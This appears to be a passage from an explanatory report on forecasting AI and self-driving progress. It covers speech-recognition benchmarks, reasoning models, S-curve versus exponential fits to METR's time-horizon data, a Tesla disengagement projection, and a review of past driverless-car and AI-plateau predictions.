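Speech recognition is easier to judge because many laboratories tested their systems on American telephone conversations from the same collection, Switchboard. The usual score is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. IBM's researchers put their own rate at 43% in 1995 and 15.2% in 2004. Progress then nearly stopped for the rest of the decade. The American government programme that had paid for much of the work gave way to one focused on Arabic and Mandarin broadcasts, so the stall may partly reflect less effort.

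The systems of that period cut speech into short slices and used a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of bell curves, to score how well each slice matched each possible sound. Such a model needs many bell curves to describe data that lie close to a curved surface, while a neural network can describe the same data with far fewer parameters (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*). Researchers had tried networks with one hidden layer about 20 years earlier, but the gains were too small to replace the mixture models, and nobody could yet train deeper networks on large amounts of speech.

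In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Seide, Li and Yu of Microsoft replaced the mixtures with a deep network. The table shows word error rates on two sets of telephone calls, with a comparison that Hinton and colleagues added.

| System | Hours of training speech | First test (%) | Second test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 309 | 27.4 | 23.6 |
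| Deep network | 309 | 18.5 | 16.1 |
| Best older systems | 2,000 | 18.6 | 17.1 |

The deep network made about a third fewer errors than an older system trained on the same data. The best older systems did almost as well, but they used over six times as much speech and adjusted to each speaker's voice. The deep network's error rate of 16.1% was also no clear improvement on IBM's 15.2% from 2004, although those figures come from different recordings.

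The larger benefit came later. On the second test, IBM reached an error rate of 8.0% in 2015, and Microsoft reached 5.9% in 2016 and 5.1% in 2017. Those systems also used newer types of network and more data, so the 2011 change was not the only cause of the improvement. Microsoft measured professional transcribers' error rate at 5.9% and IBM measured it at 5.1%, so by 2017 there was little left to gain on this test.

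### Language models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. These reports relied mainly on insiders' accounts rather than published learning curves, but they prompted many forecasts of a wider stall in AI progress.

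By then, OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, and published solutions usually leave out the false starts and checking that led to them. Reasoning training instead rewards correct final answers, so a model can learn to keep working and correct itself.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, provides the cleanest evidence. Reinforcement learning raised one model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, with no further pretraining. Larger pretraining runs still helped, though. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, scored 36.7% on the same competition in February 2025, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, scored 87.3%.

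Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same effect across many models, using four measures of ability. On three of them, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. At about the same time, developers also began using more computing power to produce answers, so reasoning training may not be the only cause.

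The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and the earlier results used for comparison covered only about a year. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, so the speed-up may be smaller in other areas. The study also doesn't show whether pretraining had stalled in late 2024, because most of the curves it compared were designed to detect acceleration.

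### How separate ceilings can form a smooth curve

At AI Day, Karpathy said that a network's design sets only an upper bound on performance, and that developers need data to get near it. A new design can raise that bound but still perform worse at first than the old design, which has had years of data and repairs.

Suppose three driving systems each have a floor, which is the lowest number of failures per 1,000 awkward junctions that the system's design allows. The floor is 100 for system A, 20 for B and 4 for C. Each system starts 400 failures above its floor, and that gap shrinks by three-quarters every year. Work on B begins in year 2, and work on C begins in year 4.

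| Year | A | B | C | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | | | 500 |
| 1 | 200 | | | 200 |
| 2 | 125 | 420 | | 125 |
| 3 | 106 | 120 | | 106 |
| 4 | 102 | 45 | 404 | 45 |
| 5 | 100 | 26 | 104 | 26 |
| 6 | 100 | 22 | 29 | 22 |
| 7 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 100 | 20 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 9 | 100 | 20 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Customers who always have the best system see uneven progress. Failures fall by only 15% in the third year, then by 58% in the fourth. But somebody who checks every three years sees 500, 106, 22 and 4.4 failures. The number falls to about a fifth each time, so the four points lie almost exactly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale. That line depends on new systems arriving on time. If the company had never built C, there would still be about 20 failures in year 9.

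In year 3, B still fails more often than A, so a manager who compared only their current results would cancel B a year before it cut failures by more than half. The same manager might have rejected Tesla's learned planner before it had been trained on a million clips. Each system's rate of improvement is a better guide, although a young system can improve quickly and then plateau at a worse level than the old one.

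### When more of the same is enough

Some of this evidence also supports patience with an existing approach. Tesla's planner went from poor to good because the team gave it more clips. The older speech systems cut their errors by about a third with more data and extra processing, without deep networks. Tesla's small model improved so quickly in early 2026 that its intended replacement fell behind. In the addition experiment by Lyle and colleagues, a network that seemed stuck needed only a higher learning rate.

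Continuing with the same method makes sense if error still falls by a steady proportion each time the data doubles and the next doubling is affordable. If that doubling costs too much, a new method becomes attractive even if the old one could still improve. In speech recognition, the deep network saved laboratories from collecting another 1,700 hours of recordings. Changing the method makes the most sense when the model lacks necessary information, as Tesla's single-image network did.

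The claim that only new methods end plateaus can also become true by definition. If progress resumes after a team makes its network ten times larger, one person can call that a new method and another can call it more computing power. Testing the claim requires deciding what counts as a new method before knowing whether the change worked.

All three histories also end in success, so they make escapes from a plateau look more common than they are. Suppose 100 projects stall, 20 find a better method, and the other 80 close. Someone who later studies the products still on sale will find that all of them escaped. Argo AI, a self-driving company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022, so nobody will learn whether one more redesign would have been enough. Surviving companies also abandon ideas before they reach a product, and they seldom publish the results.

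## Why can a fitted curve not say when progress will stall?

Forecasters often fit a curve to past results and extend it. They can learn almost nothing from even a close fit about where progress will stop, because growth towards a distant ceiling looks nearly the same as growth without one.

### Three curves that start alike

Suppose that a measure of ability, *y*, starts at 1. On an exponential curve, *y* grows at a rate equal to its current size, so it reaches *e*<sup>*t*</sup> at time *t*. On an S-curve with a ceiling of *K*, the growth rate is *y*(1 − *y*/*K*), and the value at time *t* is

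*y* = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) · *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>)

The table compares the exponential with two S-curves.

| Time | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| 4 | 55 | 52 | 36 |
| 5 | 148 | 129 | 60 |
| 6 | 403 | 288 | 80 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 749 | 97 |

At time 2, all three values are within about 6% of each other, but at time 6 the exponential is five times as high as the lower S-curve.

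The ceiling affects the early data only through the fraction *y*/*K*. When *y* is about 7, a ceiling of 100 slows growth by 7%, and a ceiling of 1,000 slows it by 0.7%. Every early measurement helps establish the growth rate, but hardly any depend noticeably on the ceiling.

A real forecaster has a harder task because they don't know the growth rate either. An exponential that grows 3% more slowly than the one in the table matches the lower S-curve at times 0 and 2 and differs from it by only 1.4% at time 1. At time 6, that exponential reaches 335, while the S-curve reaches 80. If each measurement has a random error of 10%, the forecaster would need more than 300 measurements at each of the first three times for that 1.4% gap to reach two standard errors.

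A high R² is weak evidence that growth will continue. Fitting an exponential to the lower S-curve at times 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, by drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the values, gives an R² of 0.99. Yet the curve passed its midpoint at time 4.6, so its growth was already slowing by the last measurement.

Short forecasts are more reliable. Extended from time 2, the three curves give values between 17 and 20 for time 3, which would be accurate enough for many purposes. The curves diverge seriously only after several more doublings, but long-range forecasts of AI usually extend that far.

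### How much of an S-curve is enough?

Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker measured this problem by running about 35,000 fits on simulated data. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the confidence level for similar conditions as 95%.

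The 20% error applies only when the data cover half the range, which is a demanding condition. The lower S-curve in the table reaches half its ceiling at time 4.6, when the exponential is at 99, already double the S-curve's value. By the time a forecaster can estimate the ceiling well, anyone who relied on the exponential has already made a large mistake.

Modis warns that fitted S-curves also tend to level off too early and too low, especially when the data are noisy. The remedy in the 2007 article is to fit the data several times, weighting the points differently each time, and keep the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Modis replied to critics that 18% was within the expected error. That is fair, but the simulated error rates don't account for the judgement involved in choosing the highest of several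 fits.

Those error rates also assume that growth follows a single S-curve. Modis says a forecast holds if people keep taking the same kinds of action as in the period the data cover. If competitors launched powerful new products many times during that period, another launch is no reason to abandon the forecast. By the same reasoning, a curve fitted to ten years of a company's products, including redesigns, assumes the redesigns will continue.

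Epidemic peaks are similarly hard to predict. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. Growth had already slowed, but the model gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring the epidemic to a peak, and a 74% chance that growth would continue at a slower exponential rate. Cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so nobody knows whether the original measures would have been enough.

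The team also found a wide spread of possible futures when it fitted simulated data with no noise, partly because its fitting method still allowed for noise. With perfect data and a known formula, three points would determine an S-curve exactly. AI forecasters have neither, and a new training method can change the curve just as a stricter lockdown did.

### METR's trend and its missing ceiling

The best-known fitted curve in AI comes from METR, a research non-profit. It tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the leading models released rose from two seconds to 110 minutes, doubling about every seven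 months.

An exponential fitted the 12 leading models with an R² of at least 0.96, while a straight line and a hyperbola fitted poorly. In an appendix, the team explains that it did not fit an S-curve because the early part of one looks like an exponential. Until growth shows signs of levelling off, the team considers it "essentially impossible" to forecast whether a plateau will come, when it will start or how long it will last. The team also expected curves with more parameters to overfit so few models.

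An S-curve with a high enough ceiling would fit METR's time-horizon data as well as an exponential does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the organisation updates, nevertheless calls an S-curve a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The page also gives the real objection to fitting an S-curve, which is that tiny differences in the early data produce wildly different ceilings. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data with a midpoint in June 2025, but they agree that data alone cannot rule out either shape.

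Steady growth rules out very low ceilings. On an S-curve, a system at one-fifth of its ceiling grows proportionally a fifth more slowly than it did at the start. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 166 to 240 days, or about a fifth either way, so a slowdown of that size could easily go unnoticed. If the current doubling time were seven months, such a system would reach half its ceiling in about 11 months. So seeing no slowdown is good evidence that growth will continue for the next few months, but much weaker evidence that it will continue for the next few years.

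Kwa and colleagues still extended their line to a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They state that most of their uncertainty comes from future changes in the trend and differences between the test and real work, neither of which the interval includes.

### How the vertical axis makes or hides a plateau

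The same results can look steady, explosive or stalled depending on the scale used to measure them. Imagine a test with 100 tasks. Ten take a person one minute, ten take two minutes, ten take four, and so on up to 512. A model that solves every task of up to 16 minutes scores 50%. If each new release can solve tasks twice as long, the next five score 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%.

On a chart of scores, these releases form a straight line. On a chart of task length, they rise from 16 minutes to 512 and seem to accelerate. The next release can solve tasks of 1,024 minutes, but the test has no harder tasks left, so it scores 100%, the same as the release before it. The chart of scores therefore shows a plateau, even though progress was the same throughout.

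Mistakes in a test make the plateau appear earlier. Suppose 2% of the tasks have a wrong answer key, so that even a perfect system fails them. If a system's true failure rate falls from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%, its measured failure rate falls from 11.8% to 3.0% and then to 2.1%. The first tenfold improvement removes three-quarters of the measured failures, and the second removes less than a third. Developers looking at the last two scores could easily conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

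Faulty tasks matter most for measuring high reliability. METR (2026) warns that scores on a flawed benchmark might level off at 98%, which would make every model's estimated 99% time horizon zero. Measuring that horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than one in 100 of them faulty.

Time horizon has no fixed maximum, unlike a percentage score, but equal steps on its chart need not represent equal improvements. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty partly from which systems solved it, rather than assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily outside that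 range.

A system therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AI ability improved at a constant rate, the time horizon would rise quickly through the flat region and then appear to slow down. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted unseen results better than the standard method did on all 12 of their measures, with the largest gains for systems whose time horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential trend.

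Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the systems' estimated abilities without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these points almost matched METR's original chart, which has a logarithmic axis. The same results form a nearly straight line when the axis shows ability and a steeply accelerating curve when it shows hours. Both axes are valid, but "exponential progress" describes the hours. They add that longer tasks may bring another unusually flat or steep region, so a future bend in the chart could come from the tasks alone.

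METR's test also has an upper limit. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and examined how much that estimate depended on the statistical method. Reasonable alternatives gave results that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to just over seven hours.

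In one check, METR changed all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, and the estimate surprisingly fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it had crossed 50% success at a longer task length.

Adding more long tasks narrows the error bounds. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper error bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But at one doubling every seven months, a factor of 2.3 still equals more than eight months of progress. The test could therefore miss a half-year stall among the best models, and a few unlucky results could look like a stall.

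### Roth's projection for Tesla

Roth's forecast for Tesla shows how these problems affect a predicted date. By June 2026, the company's supervised cars were going about 1,950 miles between critical disengagements, according to the volunteers' records. Roth asks when they will reach about 30,000 city miles, the level at which Waymo supposedly removed its safety drivers. Roth converts this to about 48,000 miles on all roads, because about 62% of the volunteers' miles are in cities.

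The target is 24.6 times the current distance, or about 4.6 doublings (2<sup>4.6</sup> is about 24). At 0.97 years per doubling, that takes about four and a half years, which puts the date at the end of 2030 or, as Roth puts it, around 2031.

The calculation is correct, but its inputs are uncertain. In Roth's fit, the two most recent of the six points carry 76% of the weight. With corrected release dates and equal weights, the doubling time is about 1.5 years. The conversion from city miles matters less. Going directly from v14.3's 853 city miles to 30,000 takes 5.1 doublings. The table starts each calculation in June 2026.

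| Assumption | Doublings | Years per doubling | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth's figures | 4.6 | 0.97 | End of 2030 |
| City miles only | 5.1 | 0.97 | Mid-2031 |
| Roth's figures and one two-year stall | 4.6 | 0.97 | End of 2032 |
| Corrected dates, equal weights | 4.6 | 1.5 | Mid-2033 |
| Corrected dates, equal weights and one two-year stall | 4.6 | 1.5 | Mid-2035 |

A two-year stall is realistic, since the volunteers' records already contain one. If progress then resumes at the old rate, the stall delays the target by two years.

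A forecaster who drew a new line during the stall would probably make a larger error than one who extended the earlier trend. From early 2022 to June 2026, the distance rose from 128 miles to 1,950, doubling on average every 1.1 years. If it were still 1,950 in June 2028, the average doubling time since 2022 would be 1.6 years, and a line with that slope would reach the target in about 2036. If the distance then went back to doubling every 0.97 years, the cars would reach the target at the end of 2032. The new line's date would be more than three years too late, compared with two years too early for the earlier trend.

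Roth describes the uncertainty in two ways that do not agree. In the main text, Roth gives an optimistic date of 2030 and a conservative date of 2033, and calls this range a 90% prediction interval. In the notes on method, the top of the 90% interval for distance is about 100 times its bottom by 2032.

Roth's central line is at roughly 100,000 miles at the start of 2032, so an interval that wide runs from about 10,000 miles to a million. The lower edge is only about a fifth of the 48,000-mile target, and it would not reach the target until 2034 even if the interval stopped widening. The conservative date of 2033 is therefore too early to be the end of a 90% interval. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty in a line fitted to six points, but it still assumes that the line stays straight, without a stall, and that the unsourced Waymo threshold is correct.

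Roth also projects a date for each state, such as about 2030 or 2031 for Texas and between 2033 and 2035 for California and Oregon. Each projection starts from the state's own record but uses the national rate of improvement. Roth then cites the chart as evidence that the same improvement applies everywhere at once. The chart cannot show that, because Roth assumed it when drawing the lines. If Tesla's software improves faster on wide suburban roads than in snow or dense cities, the gaps between states will grow.

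The forecast also depends on which milestone is chosen. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin with no one supervising from inside the car while its customers' cars were still far below Roth's threshold. Using the projection to predict Tesla's first driverless rides would have given a date about five years too late. This does not refute Roth, because Roth's target covers all the roads that customers use, while a company can start a driverless service on a few roads it has chosen and tested.

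But location alone does not explain the difference, because even in Texas the volunteers went only 2,524 miles between critical disengagements, about a nineteenth of the threshold. Tesla's service area may be much easier than the average Texas road, or its robotaxis may run better software than its customers' cars. Owners may also take over in situations the car would have handled, or Tesla may have accepted more risk than Roth's threshold allows. Each explanation implies a different date for driverless travel on all roads, and the curve of miles between disengagements cannot distinguish among them.

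## How have forecasts of driverless cars and of AI plateaus fared?

Predicted dates for the arrival of driverless cars have usually been years too early. Several well-known predictions that AI was about to level off have instead underestimated progress, and one of them was proved wrong within days.

### Promised dates for driverless cars

Musk has set a new date for self-driving Teslas almost every year since 2016. Other companies made similar promises, mostly in 2016 and 2017.

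| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | A taxi without a steering wheel in commercial service in 2021 | Argo AI, Ford's self-driving partner, closed in 2022 |
| Lyft's president, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 with nobody touching the controls | An owner reported a coast-to-coast drive of this kind at the end of 2025 |
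| General Motors, November 2017 | A large robotaxi service in 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 and lost its funding in 2024 |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | About 1,300 in December 2026 |
| Musk, April 2022 | Full self-driving solved that year | Owners still had to supervise their cars in 2026 |
| Musk, July 2025 | Robotaxis available to half of the American population by the end of the year | Service in two metropolitan areas, with staff in the cars |

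The million robotaxis Musk promised were to be customers' own cars, made driverless by a software update. Tesla had sold roughly enough cars by the end of 2020, but the software wasn't ready. Six years after the deadline, Tesla has about 1,300 robotaxis.

Some forecasts are harder to score. In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Waymo began giving rides to the public in Phoenix in April 2017, with a safety driver in the car, and opened its driverless service there in 2020. Brin was right if a ride with a safety driver counts, and otherwise three years too early.

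Musk has also set targets in miles. Tesla's published plan of July 2016 said that worldwide regulatory approval would take about six billion miles of driving. In January 2026, Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needed roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Tesla's fleet passed that total in May 2026, but owners were still supervising their cars when v15 arrived in November.

If error falls with mileage as a power law, going from five billion miles to ten removes the same share of the removable error as going from one billion to two, so the learning curve has no special point at 10 billion. A mileage target predicts safety only if somebody has measured how the failure rate falls with mileage, and Musk gave no such measurement.

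### Extrapolation, money and tight schedules

On a call with investors in July 2023, Musk again blamed the missed dates on curves that rise steeply and then flatten. He joked about being "the boy who cried FSD", then predicted that the cars would drive better than people by the end of the year.

Extrapolation probably explains some of these errors, but Musk's promised dates seem to have depended little on measured progress. The volunteers' records show no net improvement between March 2023 and April 2025, so extrapolating from them would have given no date. Yet in July 2023 Musk promised success within months, and in October 2024 he promised unsupervised driving in Texas and California the following year. He may have been watching unreleased versions that were improving faster, but outsiders could not check this.

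Tesla also had a financial reason to name early dates. It has sold a Full Self-Driving option since October 2016, and by September 2022 was charging American customers $15,000 for it. The option is worth much more to a buyer who expects the car to drive itself next year than to one who expects to wait ten years. In June 2022, Musk said solving self-driving was the difference between Tesla being worth a lot of money and being worth basically nothing. That gave him a reason to sound confident, though it doesn't show that his confidence was false.

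Musk has also admitted to setting aggressive schedules on purpose. In the April 2022 interview with Chris Anderson, he argued that a team will use all the time it has, so a company should set short deadlines. A date with a 20% chance of success may be useful inside a company, but an outsider who treats it as a forecast will be wrong four times in five. Assuming independent results, seven misses in a row would happen about one time in five with targets that each had a 20% chance, but only one time in 128 with targets that each had an even chance. Musk's dates therefore look much more like stretch targets than best guesses.

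The other companies' promises could have been honest extrapolations or exaggerations meant to attract investors. Ford, General Motors and Lyft had all seen the same rapid progress, and all were competing for investment. Jim Hackett, then Ford's chief executive, said in April 2019 that the company had overestimated how soon self-driving cars would arrive. His admission is consistent with honest extrapolation but doesn't rule out exaggeration.

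### A sceptic's dates

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. Many give the earliest year in which something might happen. He wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service before 2022, even one with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours. That was about right, since Waymo's earlier service covered suburbs of Phoenix, and paid driverless rides began in San Francisco in 2022.

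Brooks was much too pessimistic about the next step, a taxi service that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere in even a limited part of a major city. He predicted that none would arrive before 2032, but Waymo opened one to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Brooks has argued in later scorecards that a car is not truly driverless if remote staff stand ready to help it. His prediction has not been proved wrong under that definition, but most passengers would say that the car had no driver.

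A "no earlier than" date is also easier to get right than an ordinary forecast. If Brooks had written "no earlier than 2022" and the service had arrived in 2040, the prediction would still be correct. The scorecards are therefore good evidence that the companies' dates were too early, since Brooks said so in advance, but weaker evidence that a sceptic can predict when something will happen.

### The S-curve of February 2026

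Ge and two colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania made the most precise recent case for an AI plateau. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where it rises most steeply, fell on 6 June 2025. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at that point, and the best models then had time horizons of a little under two hours, so the fitted ceiling must be somewhere near four hours.

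The result depends heavily on how the fit weights errors. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 20% error counts equally for every model. The S-curve fit minimises the squared error in the time horizon itself, so a 20% error adds 1,024 square minutes for a model with a 160-minute horizon but less than 0.0001 for GPT-2, whose horizon is two seconds. The last few models therefore determine almost the whole curve, and the first five years of exponential growth have little effect on it.

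Ge and colleagues also built a two-part model that multiplies a base model's ability by a factor for reasoning training. They tried three shapes for the two parts. The table shows how far each curve was from the measured time horizons.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two parts, each an S-curve | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two parts, each a flexible curve (spline) | 512 |
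| Two parts, each an exponential | 2,875 |

If the horizons are in minutes, the single S-curve is typically off by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. But Ge and colleagues measured these errors on the same 15 models they had used to fit the curves. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two, and it is the only curve in the table that they fitted by minimising this error. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for these reasons.

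In the two-part model, the base-model part reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning part was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's line until early July 2026, then levels off.

The team supports this model with a theorem. Suppose that overall ability is the product of *k* technologies, each following its own S-curve:

*f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − α) · σ(*x* − 2α) · … · σ(*x* − *k*α)

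Here *x* is time, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) is a standard S-curve with a ceiling of 1, and α is the gap between one technology's inflection and the next, which must be at least 2. Well before its inflection, each technology grows roughly as *e*<sup>*x*</sup>, so at first the product grows as *e*<sup>*kx*</sup>. Each time a technology levels off, it stops adding to the growth rate, so with four technologies the rate falls from about 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. Once the last inflection has passed, the product is at least a quarter of its maximum, so it can at most quadruple.

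According to the theorem, a long exponential trend might end because developers run out of new technologies to multiply together. The theorem can't be used to predict when that will happen, because the number of technologies is an assumption. It also implies that proportional growth should slow gradually before the plateau, but Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon measured by METR had sped up.

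The paper says it aims to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, without offering "a rigorous forecast" of its own, and it calls continued exponential growth plausible. But its abstract says the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term, and its conclusion calls the growth "plateauing or possibly linear". Those claims are strong enough to test against later models.

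### What later models scored

The single S-curve was wrong before the paper appeared. METR's list of updates shows that it added Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. That model's time horizon was about five hours, above the ceiling the curve implied. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the paper's date, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours.

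Both estimates are rough. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the rest would take. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower end is above four hours, though, which is enough to reject the S-curve's ceiling.

The two-part model took longer to fail because it predicted little slowing before July 2026. That November, METR published new measurements using longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A working week is roughly ten times the single S-curve's ceiling, and growth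 at that pace is incompatible with a curve that flattened in the summer.

In the same update, models did worse on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap in ability, but it would take several measurements over time to tell whether the gap is closing or progress has plateaued.

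*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a stronger case for slower growth, using results from work inside AI companies. It estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. The forecasts it criticises imply tasks 33 and 41 times as long. It also argues that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted.

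Whether progress looks slow depends on the success rate one picks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates for two ranges of task length.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a METR-style curve to the two figures for each month gives an estimate of the task length that agents would complete half the time. It rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. The length for 80% success rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are weak because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the measured range. Still, the same data can show rapid growth in the length of tasks that agents sometimes complete and very little growth in the length of those they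 complete reliably.

### How long should a trend last?

The blogger Scott Alexander criticised the S-curve paper in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). Alexander accepts that every exponential must flatten eventually, but objects to forecasters who assume the flattening begins when they make their forecast. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. Energy forecasters wrongly expected the growth of solar power to level off year after year. The S-curve paper comes first in Alexander's list of such mistakes.

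For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander proposes Lindy's law, the rule that a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. In the post's version, a trend that has lasted *T* years has a probability of *T*/(*T* + *t*) of lasting at least *t* more. If we date rapid progress in AI from 2019, *T* is seven years. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22%, and the chance that it lasts at least another seven is 50%.

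The answer depends on when the trend began. Reasoning models arrived in September 2024, 20 months before Alexander wrote. If they started a new trend, it had about a 55% chance of ending within two years of his writing. The rule also assumes that someone observes the trend at a random point in its life, but people usually start arguing about a trend after it has become dramatic.

The airspeed record, one of Alexander's own examples, rose through several generations of engine and then plateaued at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. Lindy's law would have predicted decades of further records. Alexander notes that engineers and economists could have done better, because they knew the limits of the engines and what governments would pay for. Anyone predicting an AI plateau should therefore name the limit that will cause it. Ge and colleagues predicted that gains from reasoning training would run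 out, but they had no independent evidence of when.

### The "wall" of late 2024

The S-curve paper followed an earlier round of plateau predictions. After reports in November 2024 that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns. Many commentators concluded that AI progress was hitting a wall.

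As a prediction about what AI would be able to do, this failed within a year. The best time horizon rose from under an hour in November 2024 to about five hours a year later. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have risen only about 3.3-fold.

A narrower prediction, that companies would stop getting ahead by making pretraining runs ever larger, did better for a while. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one behind GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. They stress that companies reveal too little for anyone to be sure. If the estimate is correct, people who expected this method to stall were partly right, but they wrongly assumed that no other method would take over, as reasoning training did.

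### A forecaster who guessed too low

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, published predictions for the year. The best measured time horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. On 5 March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that these forecasts were much too conservative.

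The reason was Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon of 12 hours was already half of 24 hours with ten months to go. Cotra did not take the estimate literally but noted that the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's tests that were longer than eight hours. In the same post, which the Effective Altruism Forum republished as *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026.

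One argument for the higher figure is that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. A team can divide a month's work into parts that take a few days each, but ten people couldn't usefully split an hour of debugging. An agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by delegating parts of them to other agents. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months.

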